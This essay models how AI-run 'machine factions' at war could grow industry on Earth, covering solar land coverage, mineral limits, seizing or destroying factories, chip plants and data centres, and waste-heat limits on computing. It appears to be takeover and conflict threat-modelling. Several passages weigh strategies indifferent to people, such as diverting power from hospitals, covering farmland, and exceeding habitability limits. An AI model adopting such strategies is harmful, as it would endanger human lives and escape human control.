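Earth has about 1.48 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land. If Binder's film covered all of it and produced 40 watts per square metre everywhere, the total would be

1.48 × 10¹⁴ m² × 40 W/m² ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁵ W, or about 6 PW

Humanity uses 19 TW, so this is roughly 300 times present energy use. It takes log₂(5,900 ÷ 19) ≈ 8.3 doublings to get there.

The 6 PW figure is somewhat high. Average sunlight on land is closer to 185 watts per square metre than 200, and about a tenth of the land is Antarctica, where the sun disappears for months. By Binder's figures, batteries and long power lines would lose about a third of the output, leaving about 4 PW of steady supply. But even halving the ceiling would remove only one doubling, so eight is still a fair round number.

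A machine faction would probably start with only part of the world's industry. If it started with one percent, it would need six to seven more doublings to reach the same ceiling. The times below are based on these figures.

| Starting power | Doublings to 6 PW | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW, all present use | 8.3 | 8 years | 8 months | 17 weeks |
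| 0.19 TW, one percent of it | 15 | 15 years | 15 months | 30 weeks |

All these times assume industry already has the right mix of factories. If growth started from today's economy, the slow first doublings in Binder's model would add several years to the yearly case. The monthly and two-week cases also assume that a faction has already built the first factories for a kind of panel that nobody mass-produces yet.

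Learning would speed up growth that began at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled each time industry had doubled three times, near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, industry would go from 19 TW to the ceiling in about five years instead of eight. It would take two years if the rate doubled with every doubling of industry, and a little under seven if it doubled with every five, the two ends of their range. Nearly all the land would therefore still be uncovered after a war of a few months, unless industry was doubling every few weeks, but industry could reach the ceiling during a decade-long war even at a moderate pace.

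### Which materials run short

Binder lists how much of each element his system would need at different sizes. Comparing those amounts with today's reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably extract now, gives the power at which the system would exhaust each one.

| Element | Reserves run out at | Doublings from 19 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 61 TW | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 69 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
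| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1.1 PW | 5.9 |
| Lead | 1.6 PW | 6.4 |
| Iron | 3.2 PW | 7.4 |

The perovskite contains caesium and iodine. Binder expects that designers could leave out the caesium, and a faction could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Today's iron reserves would fall short, but other known deposits hold enough iron to cover the land with solar panels.

Copper and nickel are harder to supply. By Binder's table, copper reserves would run out when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. He writes that copper would begin to run short only after panels covered most of the land, but that holds only if the faction could also use the 5 to 6 billion tonnes that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives as the world total, much of it in undiscovered deposits. Aluminium, the usual substitute, carries the same current at half the weight but needs a thicker wire. Nickel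 goes mostly into the batteries. Known deposits on land would support about 1.4 PW, and mineral nodules on one stretch of the Pacific floor contain another 270 million tonnes, enough to raise that to about 2.4 PW. Beyond that, a faction would have to find more nickel or make its batteries from something else.

Mining costs rise gradually as ore gets poorer, until the grade falls to a threshold. Above roughly 0.1 percent copper, the metal forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Below that, its atoms sit inside ordinary minerals, and extraction may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Above the threshold, scarcity slows growth very little, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that declining ores would take about 0.02 a year off the growth rate over the first few doublings.

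Miners now process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so the 5.3 billion tonnes of copper that Binder's system needs at full size would require digging and crushing about a trillion tonnes of rock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current copper production at about 23 million tonnes a year, so producing that much would take about 230 years at today's rate. A faction could do it in months only because its excavators and mills would multiply along with its panels.

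### Adding the sea

The oceans cover about 2.4 times as much area as the land. If floating panels worked as well as those on land, they would add about 14 PW and bring the total to 20 PW. That is less than two further doublings, or about 25 days of growth at one doubling every two weeks. Binder designed his film for solid ground. On open water it would also need floats, moorings and protection from waves, so it would take longer to generate the energy used to build the system.

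Better panels would add even less. An ideal panel with two absorbing layers could convert about 46 percent of sunlight, compared with 25 percent for Binder's film, a gain of less than one doubling. Even with perfect panels on every square metre of land and sea, solar growth on Earth would stop after about 11 doublings. Waste heat might stop it sooner. A faction that wanted to keep growing would have to use nuclear power or leave the planet.

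### What happens to farmland and wild land

Panels would cover little of the land during most of this growth. Supplying all of today's energy use with Binder's film would take about 475,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Spain.

| Doublings from 19 TW | Power | Share of land under panels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 TW | 0.3% |
| 2 | 76 TW | 1.3% |
| 4 | 300 TW | 5% |
| 5 | 610 TW | 10% |
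| 6 | 1.2 PW | 21% |
| 7 | 2.4 PW | 41% |
| 8 | 4.9 PW | 82% |

Crops grow on about a tenth of the world's land, and deserts and other barren ground make up nearly a fifth. In principle, a faction could therefore complete almost six doublings without covering a field or a forest. Most of the destruction would come in the last two or three doublings, which would take over two years if industry doubled every year but only about five weeks if it doubled every two weeks. People watching the panels spread would have little time to react, because industry would already be halfway through its doublings when panels covered 5 percent of the land.

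A faction at war would prefer to build on open, level ground close to its existing factories, so it might not use the deserts first. With batteries, Binder's system generates the energy used to build it in 4.3 days if the factories stand beside the panels, but in 28 days if the power has to travel 3,000 kilometres. Long lines are also easy to cut. Much of the open, level ground near factories is farmland. Five doublings from present energy use would mean covering a tenth of the land, which in the worst case could include every field on Earth.

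Few plants would survive under the film, since it lies flat on the ground and blocks most of the light. The film would also contain about two grams of lead per square metre, and a faction would have to collect and recycle it every year to keep the lead out of the soil. Mines and roads would damage wild land even where there were no panels. At sea, floating panels would shade the plankton that carry out nearly half of the world's photosynthesis.

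A faction could avoid most of this damage by putting panels only on barren land, but it would have about a fifth of the solar power of a rival that covered everything.

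## Are Earth's existing factories, grids and data centres worth capturing?

Earth has a great deal of industry that a faction could capture instead of building its own. Forethought estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion by multiplying annual world output of about $100 trillion by four, a rough ratio of capital to output. Some of that total is probably housing and offices, but the rest includes every working mine, power station and factory on Earth.

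Growing to that size from a small base takes time. Forethought imagines a company that owns $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world. It would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought would bet against such growth soon after AI matches human ability, though a later note calls it more plausible once AI has greatly improved itself. The faction with the best AI might also be short of factories. Forethought expects most manufacturing to happen outside the US even if the US had a big lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere.

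### What a captured factory saves

Suppose a faction captures working industry equal in size to its own. It now has as much as it would otherwise have had one doubling time later. If its industry doubles every year, the capture saves a year. If its industry doubles every two weeks, the capture saves two weeks. More generally, capturing *f* times its own industry saves a faction with doubling time *T*

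time saved = *T* × log₂(1 + *f*)

A faction that started with one percent of the world's industry and seized the rest would save 6.6 doublings of growth, or between six and seven years in the slow case and 13 weeks in the fast one.

Captured plants rarely work at once. While a faction spends time *r* on repairs, its own industry keeps growing, so the plant is a smaller addition by the time it restarts:

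time saved = *T* × log₂(1 + *f* × 2^(−*r*/*T*))

The table applies this to captured industry equal to the faction's own on the day of capture, and leaves out the resources needed for repairs.

| Doubling time | Prize works at once | Restarts after 1 month | Restarts after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 11.5 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 30 days | 18 days | 16 hours |
| 2 weeks | 14 days | 4 days | under 4 minutes |

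Fighting to capture Earth's industry also slows a faction's growth. By the arithmetic Binder uses for two competing countries, a faction that diverts half its output to a campaign grows half as fast. If the captured industry is as large as the faction's own at the time of capture, the faction ends up with more than it would have had without fighting only if the campaign lasts less than two of its normal doubling times. That limit is two years in the slow case and four weeks in the fast one.

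Capture also takes industry away from the enemy, and that part of the gain does not shrink as growth speeds up. If one of two equal factions captures half of the other's industry, it ends up with three times as much as its rival, compared with twice as much if it destroys that half instead. Either advantage would last as long as both sides grew at the same rate. Measured in doublings of the ratio between the two sides, destruction achieves nearly two-thirds of what capture does, and the attacker doesn't have to occupy or repair anything.

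### What past occupiers took

These calculations assume that a conqueror can put seized industry to use. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) examined twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies, including the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It found that ruthless invaders could make a defeated society work for them. Liberman would count a conquered economy as worth at least half as much as a committed ally's. But as *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) points out, Liberman leaves out the costs of the fighting and of retaliation by other states, and accepts that conquest usually does not pay once those are included.

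The clearest numbers come from occupied France. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) calculates that French payments to Germany came to 19.5 percent of national output in 1940, about 37 percent in each of 1941 and 1942, and 55.5 percent in 1943. Over the whole occupation, France paid 111 percent of a pre-war year's output, in addition to what the Germans seized. These percentages are somewhat too high because official output figures miss a large black market.

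German plans for French industry changed with the expected length of the war. After some early looting, Nazi policy was to turn France back into a mainly agricultural country. Hitler accepted full economic mobilisation, including in the occupied countries, only when the advance into Russia stalled in early 1942. A faction expecting a short war would have the same reason to strip factories or leave them idle.

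Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that foreign funds met between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered a third to a half of their industrial output, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. If funds are a fair measure of industry, dominating most of Europe raised Germany's resources for war by a factor of 1.33 to 1.5, or 0.4 to 0.6 of a doubling. According to Forethought, national economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so that gain equalled 12 to 18 years of ordinary growth. A faction doubling every year would grow by the same factor in five to seven months, and one doubling every two weeks would do so in about a week.

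Brooks raises two objections to Liberman's evidence. The first is that conquerors tend to pick countries that will not resist much, so the occupations that actually happened were probably easier than average. If Germany had taken Britain, it might have found the country far harder to exploit than France. The second is that the Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, looks like a loss. A 1988 report put the Soviet subsidy to its Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Both objections concern people who resist or have to be kept content, so they matter less for a conqueror that could run the factories without those people.

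### Which obstacles remain without workers

Brooks mainly argues that modern production has become harder to capture. A conqueror that could once have seized a country's whole car industry might now get only a transmission factory, with the engines coming from a second country and the body panels from a third. Companies have dispersed production most in machinery, computers and electronics, the industries a conqueror would most want. Brooks adds that skilled people can flee, that machines lose much of their use without workers trained to run them, that investors avoid occupied territory, and that close supervision discourages invention. He considers none of these points decisive alone.

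Several obstacles to using captured industry would not apply between machine factions. A captor with capable AI needs no investors, and it could work out how to run an unfamiliar lathe or rolling mill. It would have no workforce to watch for shirking, but it would have to check the machines, since the previous owner could leave faults or hostile code in their controllers. Replacing the software would remove much of that danger but add more delay.

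Machine factions would find it easier to move valuable assets out before capture. Brooks recounts that when Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait's banks in 1990, the money had already been transferred out electronically. A machine faction could likewise move its designs, process settings and AI models out of a factory, or erase them as the attackers arrived. The captor would then have working machines but no instructions for making anything difficult. This would matter little in a quarry but a great deal in a drug or chip plant.

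Dispersed supply chains remain just as much of an obstacle, because factories still need physical parts made elsewhere, and so do shortages of fuel and raw materials. According to Occhino and colleagues, Liberman blamed these shortages, rather than resistance, for the fall in output in occupied Western Europe. A captured steelworks needs ore, coal or power, and a working railway. A faction would therefore gain more from one region containing mines, power stations and machine shops than from factories of equal value scattered across ten countries. It would also need to hold that region while enemy weapons could reach it.

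Brooks also warns that an invasion can weaken the invader by wrecking foreign partners that its own firms rely on. Factions that grew out of today's companies and armies would start the war sharing suppliers, so each could cripple itself by bombing the other.

### Chip plants

Captured industry generally loses value as growth speeds up, but chip plants may be an exception. Capturing a plant saves the time needed to replace that particular plant. If solar panels and steelworks doubled every two weeks but a new chip plant took two years to build, capturing a chip plant could save two years. The hardest civilian plants to replace would be those of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips at a handful of sites and relies on ASML for its lithography machines.

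A faction that captured such a plant might not be able to run it. Forethought judges that no country could make chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. It gives the example of a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Regaining that output would take 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 22 days if it doubles every two weeks. Forethought concludes that a fast-growing country might accept the loss. This assumes that the missing stages of production can grow as quickly as everything else, which is most doubtful for chip equipment. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its plants inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, spare parts and software. AI might replace the suppliers' engineers, but the faction would still need factories to make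 the spare parts.

A factory's owner can also destroy it to keep an attacker from using it. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army journal *Parameters* that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its chip plants if China invaded, so that conquest would deprive China of chips its economy needs. Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. One objection is that China wants Taiwan mostly for political reasons, so losing the chips might not deter it. Another is that the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm the livelihood of Taiwan's own people.

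Neither objection applies much to machine factions fighting over industry. A faction about to lose a plant loses very little more by wrecking it, and it could set the plant's machines to disable themselves automatically. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could already shut down its most advanced machines in Taiwan remotely. Capturing a chip plant intact would therefore take surprise or a bargain with the owner. But the threat of sabotage deters only an attacker that wants the chips for itself, not one that just wants to deprive its rival of them.

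Finished chips are easier to use than chip plants. A captor could wipe the servers in a data centre and run its own software on them if the building still had electricity and cooling.

### Attacks on data centres and power systems in recent wars

In early March 2026, soon after the US began bombing Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the US military as their reason.

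Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over if another fails. This protects against a fire or a local power cut, but it failed during the war in the Middle East because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

Amazon first expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In mid-September, about six months after the first strikes, the company announced that it could not restore one of its three zones in the Emirates. Haranas describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. Some customers lost data permanently, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Amazon was replacing the damaged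 equipment but gave no completion date. The Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The six months reflects more than repair time, since further strikes remained possible for much of that period and Amazon had other places to put its money. An automated faction with its own stock of parts and robots might make repairs much faster. But a faction that doubled every month would have grown 64-fold in six months, so it would do better to build a new data centre than to repair an old one. Most of Amazon's customers similarly restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A machine faction with copies of its software elsewhere would lose little besides computing power in such an attack.

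Russia has targeted Ukraine's power stations and substations since October 2022. In November 2025 the state-owned company Centrenergo said one night of strikes had cut its thermal power stations' output to zero. Crews can often restore some supply within days by rerouting it, but buyers commonly wait more than a year for large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. A faction could capture an industrial district undamaged and still be unable to run it if its enemy had hit a few dozen transformers.

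### When a faction would seize, destroy or ignore industry

Capturing existing plants makes most sense in the first months of a war, while industrial growth is slow and those plants are most of the industry any faction has. The best targets would be mines, power stations and machine shops that lie close together, along with anything that takes longer to replace than to capture.

People living near captured plants would be treated differently from the French under German occupation. Germany needed French labour and conscripted 649,000 civilians for its factories, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. It also took 92 percent of France's oil and so much food that adults had to live on 1,500 calories a day. A machine faction would not need human labour, so it would have no use for conscripts, but it would also lack Germany's reason to keep workers alive. It could divert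 electricity from homes, hospitals and water pumps to the factories without losing any output. Its wish to keep the plants intact would protect residents from heavy bombing, but not from weapons that kill people without damaging machinery.

Destroying a plant is better than capturing it when a faction cannot hold it, or when the rival would get it running first. Destruction becomes more attractive as growth speeds up, because capturing a plant then saves little time, while destroying it still weakens the enemy. Destruction is probably the worst outcome for people nearby in the short run. The strikes on Amazon's data centres interrupted banking, payments and food delivery in the Gulf. Attacks on a grid also stop heating and water supply, and fires at refineries or chemical plants can poison a city.

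A faction might ignore industry that is small, remote or slow to convert, such as bakeries and clothing factories. More would fall into this class as growth continued. After eight doublings, everything standing today would be less than half a percent of total industry. People could keep using these plants until the faction wanted the land, which might be within four months if industry doubled every two weeks. The leading faction would also have a reason to destroy a plant if a weaker faction could use it. A factory that saved the leader only minutes of growth could save months for a faction that had just lost most of its own industry.

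## How much computing can Earth keep cool?

Every factory and computer a machine faction runs gives off heat. A motor loses some of its energy as heat straight away, through friction and electrical resistance. The rest does useful work, such as moving a lorry, and turns to heat in the brakes and tyres when the lorry stops. A computer turns almost all its electricity into heat within moments. A little energy stays stored for a time, for example in smelted aluminium. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use, which is accurate enough for a whole industry.

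### How the planet sheds heat

The radiation that carries Earth's heat into space is nearly all infrared. A surface that absorbs and emits perfectly radiates

*F* = σ*T*⁴

where *F* is the power leaving each square metre, *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Because of the fourth power, a 1 percent rise in absolute temperature increases the radiation by 4 percent. Averaged over the globe, Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, and it radiates almost the same amount. A bare surface would do that at 255 K, or −18 °C. The real surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared on its way out and send part of it back down.

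Balbi and Lingam add machine heat to this balance:

(*S*/4)(1 − *A*) + *Q* = τσ*T*⁴

Here *S* is sunlight at Earth's distance, divided by four because a globe has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. *A* is the share of light the planet reflects, about 0.3. *Q* is machine heat per square metre of the whole globe, and τ represents how easily infrared escapes through the air. If *T*₀ is the temperature without machines, the warming is

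Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* ÷ (*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1]

This formula holds the air and ice constant. In reality, warming adds water vapour to the air, which traps more infrared, and melts ice that reflects sunlight. The table allows for these feedbacks by scaling Catling and colleagues' estimate of 15 °C of warming for 10 PW. The planet would take decades or longer to reach the temperatures shown.

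| Added heat | Per square metre of Earth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (human energy use) | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 PW | 2 W | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 10 PW | 20 W | 6 °C | 15 °C |
| 100 PW | 196 W | 47 °C | No stable climate with oceans |

The 15 °C figure may be too low. *Climate sensitivity to ozone* (2019) compares three climate models of an Earth that receives about 10 percent more sunlight, which would heat the planet about as much as 12 PW of machine heat. Two models give average surface temperatures of 310 and 312 K, over 20 °C above today's, and the third gives 335 K.

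### Sunlight and added heat

These figures apply to energy that would not otherwise have heated the planet, such as energy from coal, fusion fuel, or satellites that beam power down. They don't apply to sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, because that sunlight becomes heat whether or not a solar panel uses it to run a machine first.

Panels still warm the planet if they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat from a panel that reflects a share *A*ₛ of the light as

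extra heat = power × (*A* − *A*ₛ) ÷ (1 − *A*ₛ)

For a perfectly black panel this is 30 percent of the power it supplies. But they assume that the panel converts everything it absorbs into usable power, and they call their result a lower bound. Binder's film delivers only about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it as electricity. Suppose that land reflects a quarter of its light and the film a twentieth. Under average sunlight of 185 watts per square metre, the film would then deliver 37 watts of electricity and absorb 37 watts that the land used to reflect, adding a watt of new heat for each watt of electricity.

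If a faction covered all the land this way to reach the 6 PW ceiling, it would add a little over 5 PW of heat and eventually warm the planet by about 8 °C. Panels that reflected the infrared light they couldn't use would add less heat. Floating panels would add almost none, since open water already absorbs more than nine-tenths of the light. A faction that wanted to limit warming would do better to put its panels at sea, although they would still shade the plankton.

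### Published estimates of the limit

Balbi and Lingam write that the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in the 1960s, when he calculated that heat from human activity would rival sunlight in under two centuries at the growth rate of the time. Their paper considers three levels of warming and uses a formula to estimate the added heat needed for each. A rapid rise of about 6 °C (10 PW) might be enough to collapse biodiversity. A rise of about 12 °C (22 PW) would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. A rise of about 42 °C (88 PW) would bring on a hot, steamy climate in which the planet could lose its water to space. Feedbacks would lower the first threshold to about 4 PW and the second to about 8 PW.

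"Waste Heat and Habitability" concludes that energy use growing at 1 percent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. A machine faction would get there far sooner because its energy use would grow faster. Going from today's 19 TW to 10 PW takes nine doublings. That is nine years at one doubling a year, or 18 weeks at one every two weeks.

The paper's estimate of the most power a civilisation could use on a habitable planet seems to contain an error. The estimate is 0.3 to 1 PW, or 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. The paper's formula gives this answer only if the range of sunlight in which a planet can keep liquid water is entered as a fraction of Earth's sunlight. The formula requires watts per square metre, which make the answer over a thousand times higher, at more than 400 PW. Neither number is much use for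 Earth, because the calculation starts with a planet that receives about a third of Earth's sunlight. The warming formula does not depend on this calculation.

In Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman considers harvesting 5 or 10 percent of Earth's sunlight, which he thinks is close to the limit of the energy use the planet can sustain. He rounds total sunlight to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so his range is 10 to 20 PW. He mentions heat release as a limit but does not calculate a temperature. His range is reasonable for very efficient panels on dark water. If nuclear plants supplied the same power, 10 PW would warm Earth by about 15 °C, and 20 PW might leave no stable climate. Shulman warns that too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans, and he would prefer to move energy-hungry industry into space.

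Nachtrieb and Smith set a much higher limit, the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C. If energy use grows 15 percent a year, they expect it to reach this limit, about 440 PW, in 67 years. Their calculation starts from 255 K, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, although the surface is already at 288 K. Starting from 288 K halves the limit, and including water vapour, which they leave out, lowers it much further.

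The most alarming estimate concerns AI directly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will constrain computing before data or capital does. They treat solar and wind power as safe and fossil and nuclear power as new heat, which is roughly right apart from the darkness of panels, but they never put a number on the planet's limit. Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), announces a 6.5-year countdown to ecological collapse. It assumes that another 0.3 °C of warming would be catastrophic, and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so

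0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ J ÷ 2.19 × 10²² J per year ≈ 6.5 years

Hardly any of that heat comes from computers. Earth is gaining heat at 1.36 watts per square metre, mainly because of greenhouse gases, while all human energy use directly adds 0.04 watts per square metre. Closing every data centre tomorrow would not change the length of the countdown. Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which AI shortens it to four or five years, but AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW throughout that period, or 10 to 20 times humanity's total energy use. They hope that AI will instead cool the planet by making human industry less wasteful, but ending all human energy use would directly remove only 3 percent of the imbalance. They are right that growth in computing must eventually meet a heat limit, but their date is not evidence about when it will.

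### The habitability limit and the machine limit

People and crops fail at much lower temperatures than hardware does. A person cannot survive for long once the air is so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools the body, and most staple crops produce little seed in extreme heat. Processors commonly run at 70 to 90 °C, and manufacturers sell chips for cars and weapons that work at 125 °C. A hotter world would still hamper machines, since cooling systems work less well when the surrounding air or water is warm, and batteries and perovskite films would probably wear out sooner. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an economy that turns farmland over to solar panels and lets pollution rise to levels that harm people but not machines. The scenario is a story, not a forecast, but waste heat could also reach levels that harm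 people and that machines can tolerate.

Water vapour probably limits how much heat machines can release on Earth. As the sea warms, the air above it becomes so moist that infrared from the surface can no longer escape to space. Only the upper part of the moist air then radiates to space, and its temperature hardly changes however hot the ground becomes, so the planet's heat loss reaches a maximum. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts this maximum at 280 to 310 watts per square metre for a planet of Earth's mass. The paper studies planets heated from within by tides, where internal heat and sunlight can together exceed the maximum even if sunlight alone would not. Machine heat would add to sunlight in the same way. Above the maximum, warming runs away, and Goldblatt and Watson calculate that it stops only at about 1,400 K, after the whole ocean has evaporated.

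Dry regions in the subtropics let extra heat escape. Leconte, Forget and colleagues included this effect in a three-dimensional climate model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013). They gradually raised the average sunlight from 341 watts per square metre, and the runaway began at about 375. If the planet still reflected 30 percent of sunlight, that increase would equal 12 PW of machine heat. Wolf and Toon's model stays stable up to 121 percent of today's sunlight, according to *Habitability and Water Loss Limits on Eccentric Planets Orbiting Main Sequence Stars* (2020). The 21 percent increase equals about 25 PW of machine heat, although temperatures in the model jump at around 15 PW. The two models differ mainly in their clouds, which speed up warming in Leconte and colleagues' model and slow it in Wolf and Toon's.

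The machine limit is therefore probably between 12 and 25 PW of added heat, compared with 4 to 8 PW for the habitability limit. A faction indifferent to life could use 1.5 to 6 times as much added power as one that kept the planet habitable. Even a sixfold advantage is fewer than three doublings, but it could easily decide a war. Machines would last longest on the water, because just before the runaway in Leconte and colleagues' model, some land reaches about 100 °C while evaporation keeps the sea surface much cooler.

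A faction could raise both limits by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper air and sunshades in space. Goldblatt and Watson doubt that either is a lasting remedy, because the particles soon fall out and the shades would need constant maintenance, but a faction at war may need them for only a few years. If it shaded Earth completely, it could release about 120 PW of its own heat without raising the average temperature. Its solar panels would be in the dark, so it would need fusion or beamed power. Plants would also lose the light they need to grow, so complete shade would raise the limit only for machines.

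### The oceans as coolant

The oceans, which *If Anyone Builds It* suggests an AI might boil off as coolant, could certainly absorb an enormous amount of heat. The figure of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree that Zhu and Zhu use is about what it takes to warm the top 320 metres of the sea. Warming all 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of seawater by one degree takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. Boiling it away means heating it by some 96 °C and then supplying 2.26 megajoules per kilogram to turn it into steam:

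1.4 × 10²¹ kg × (96 × 4,000 + 2.26 × 10⁶) J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ J

The table gives the time each step would take if none of the added heat escaped.

| Excess heat | Upper ocean warms 1 °C | Whole ocean warms 1 °C | Ocean boils away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PW | 15 years | 180 years | 120,000 years |
| 10 PW | 18 months | 18 years | 12,000 years |
| 100 PW | 8 weeks | 21 months | 1,200 years |
| 10,000 PW | 13 hours | 6 days | 12 years |

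If Earth absorbed all 174 PW of the sunlight that reaches it and radiated nothing, boiling the oceans would take about 670 years. In practice, the planet would radiate most of that energy away. Steam would also add to the air pressure, which would raise the boiling point above 100 °C. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 647 K (374 °C).

The sea's deuterium holds over 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the sea, so a faction with fusion power would run short of power stations before it ran short of fuel. Boiling the oceans in ten years takes about 12,000 PW, which is some 600,000 times what humanity uses, or 19 doublings. At that output, the faction would have passed the machine limit by a factor of several hundred, and its computers would be surrounded by steam. Gravity would keep the steam on Earth, so the heat would still have to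 leave as radiation, and a thick layer of steam makes that harder.

Cold seawater is a more practical coolant than boiling seawater, but carrying away 10 PW with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 250 million cubic metres a second, roughly 200 times the flow of all the world's rivers. No set of coastal plants could pump that much, so a faction would have to spread its computers across the open sea, where currents bring new water to them. It could also pump heat into the deep ocean to keep the surface cool for longer. 10 PW could then take up to 18 years to warm the water by one degree, as the second column of the ocean table shows.

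### Heat debt

Because the sea warms slowly, a faction can release heat now and face most of the warming later. This heat debt grows very little during a fast build-up, since an industry that keeps doubling gives off most of its heat in the last few doublings. If its power reaches *P* with a doubling time of *T*, it has released a total of

*P* × *T* ÷ ln 2

A faction that reaches 10 PW by doubling every two weeks has released 1.7 × 10²² joules, enough to warm the upper ocean by less than 0.04 °C. If it doubles every year instead, it has released 26 times as much, and the warming is about 1 °C. In either case, the industry exceeds the habitability limit for added heat before the average temperature has risen much.

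The warming after that is also slow. With the same heat capacity and feedbacks, a constant 10 PW would raise the average temperature by 6 °C in about 12 years and by 12 °C in about 36. Even at 100 PW, the upper ocean would take at least 13 years to approach 100 °C. A faction expecting the war to end within two or three years could therefore ignore both limits, as long as it planned to cut its power or leave Earth afterwards. If the heating stopped, the upper ocean would lose around two-thirds of its extra heat in a little over 20 years, but carbon dioxide from a coal-fired build-up would go on warming the planet for centuries.

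The sea gives much less protection to people who live near the machines. Spread evenly over the land, 10 PW is 68 watts per square metre, equivalent to increasing the average sunlight there by more than a third. Air stores so little heat that 10 PW could warm the whole atmosphere by 1 °C in six days if none of it passed into the sea. Winds would carry much of the heat out to sea, but industrial regions far inland could become unlivable within weeks, while the global average temperature had barely changed.

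### From watts to computing

*Natural Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the world's computers draw about 10¹¹ watts and perform 10¹⁰ operations per joule, or 10²¹ operations per second. At the same efficiency, 10 PW would support 100,000 times as many operations. Chips built for AI are considerably more efficient than that average. Shulman judges that Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, though it has less memory. A modern chip of this kind draws over 1,000 watts, according to Zhu and Zhu. If a kilowatt can run the equivalent of one brain, 10 PW could run 10 trillion, or more than 1,000 for every person alive. Chips as efficient as the brain could run 50 times as many.

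Physics allows far more. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*k*ₛ*T* ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K

where *k*ₛ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, explains that this minimum applies whatever the computer is working on. At the Landauer limit, 10 PW would pay for 3.5 × 10³⁶ erasures a second. Zhu and Zhu put the logic gates in present chips at about 100,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for nearly 17 doublings of efficiency. Reliable hardware might have to stop earlier. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) uses a reference level for reliability about 100 times above the minimum, and reaching that level would take about ten doublings.

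Efficiency gains could therefore increase computing by at least as much as raising power use from today's 19 TW to 10 PW, which takes nine doublings. Earth could keep more computing cool, though it could not shed any more watts. A faction in an arms race would probably use the gains to do more computing rather than to produce less heat. Better chips would also barely reduce the energy needed by smelters, excavators and weapons factories.

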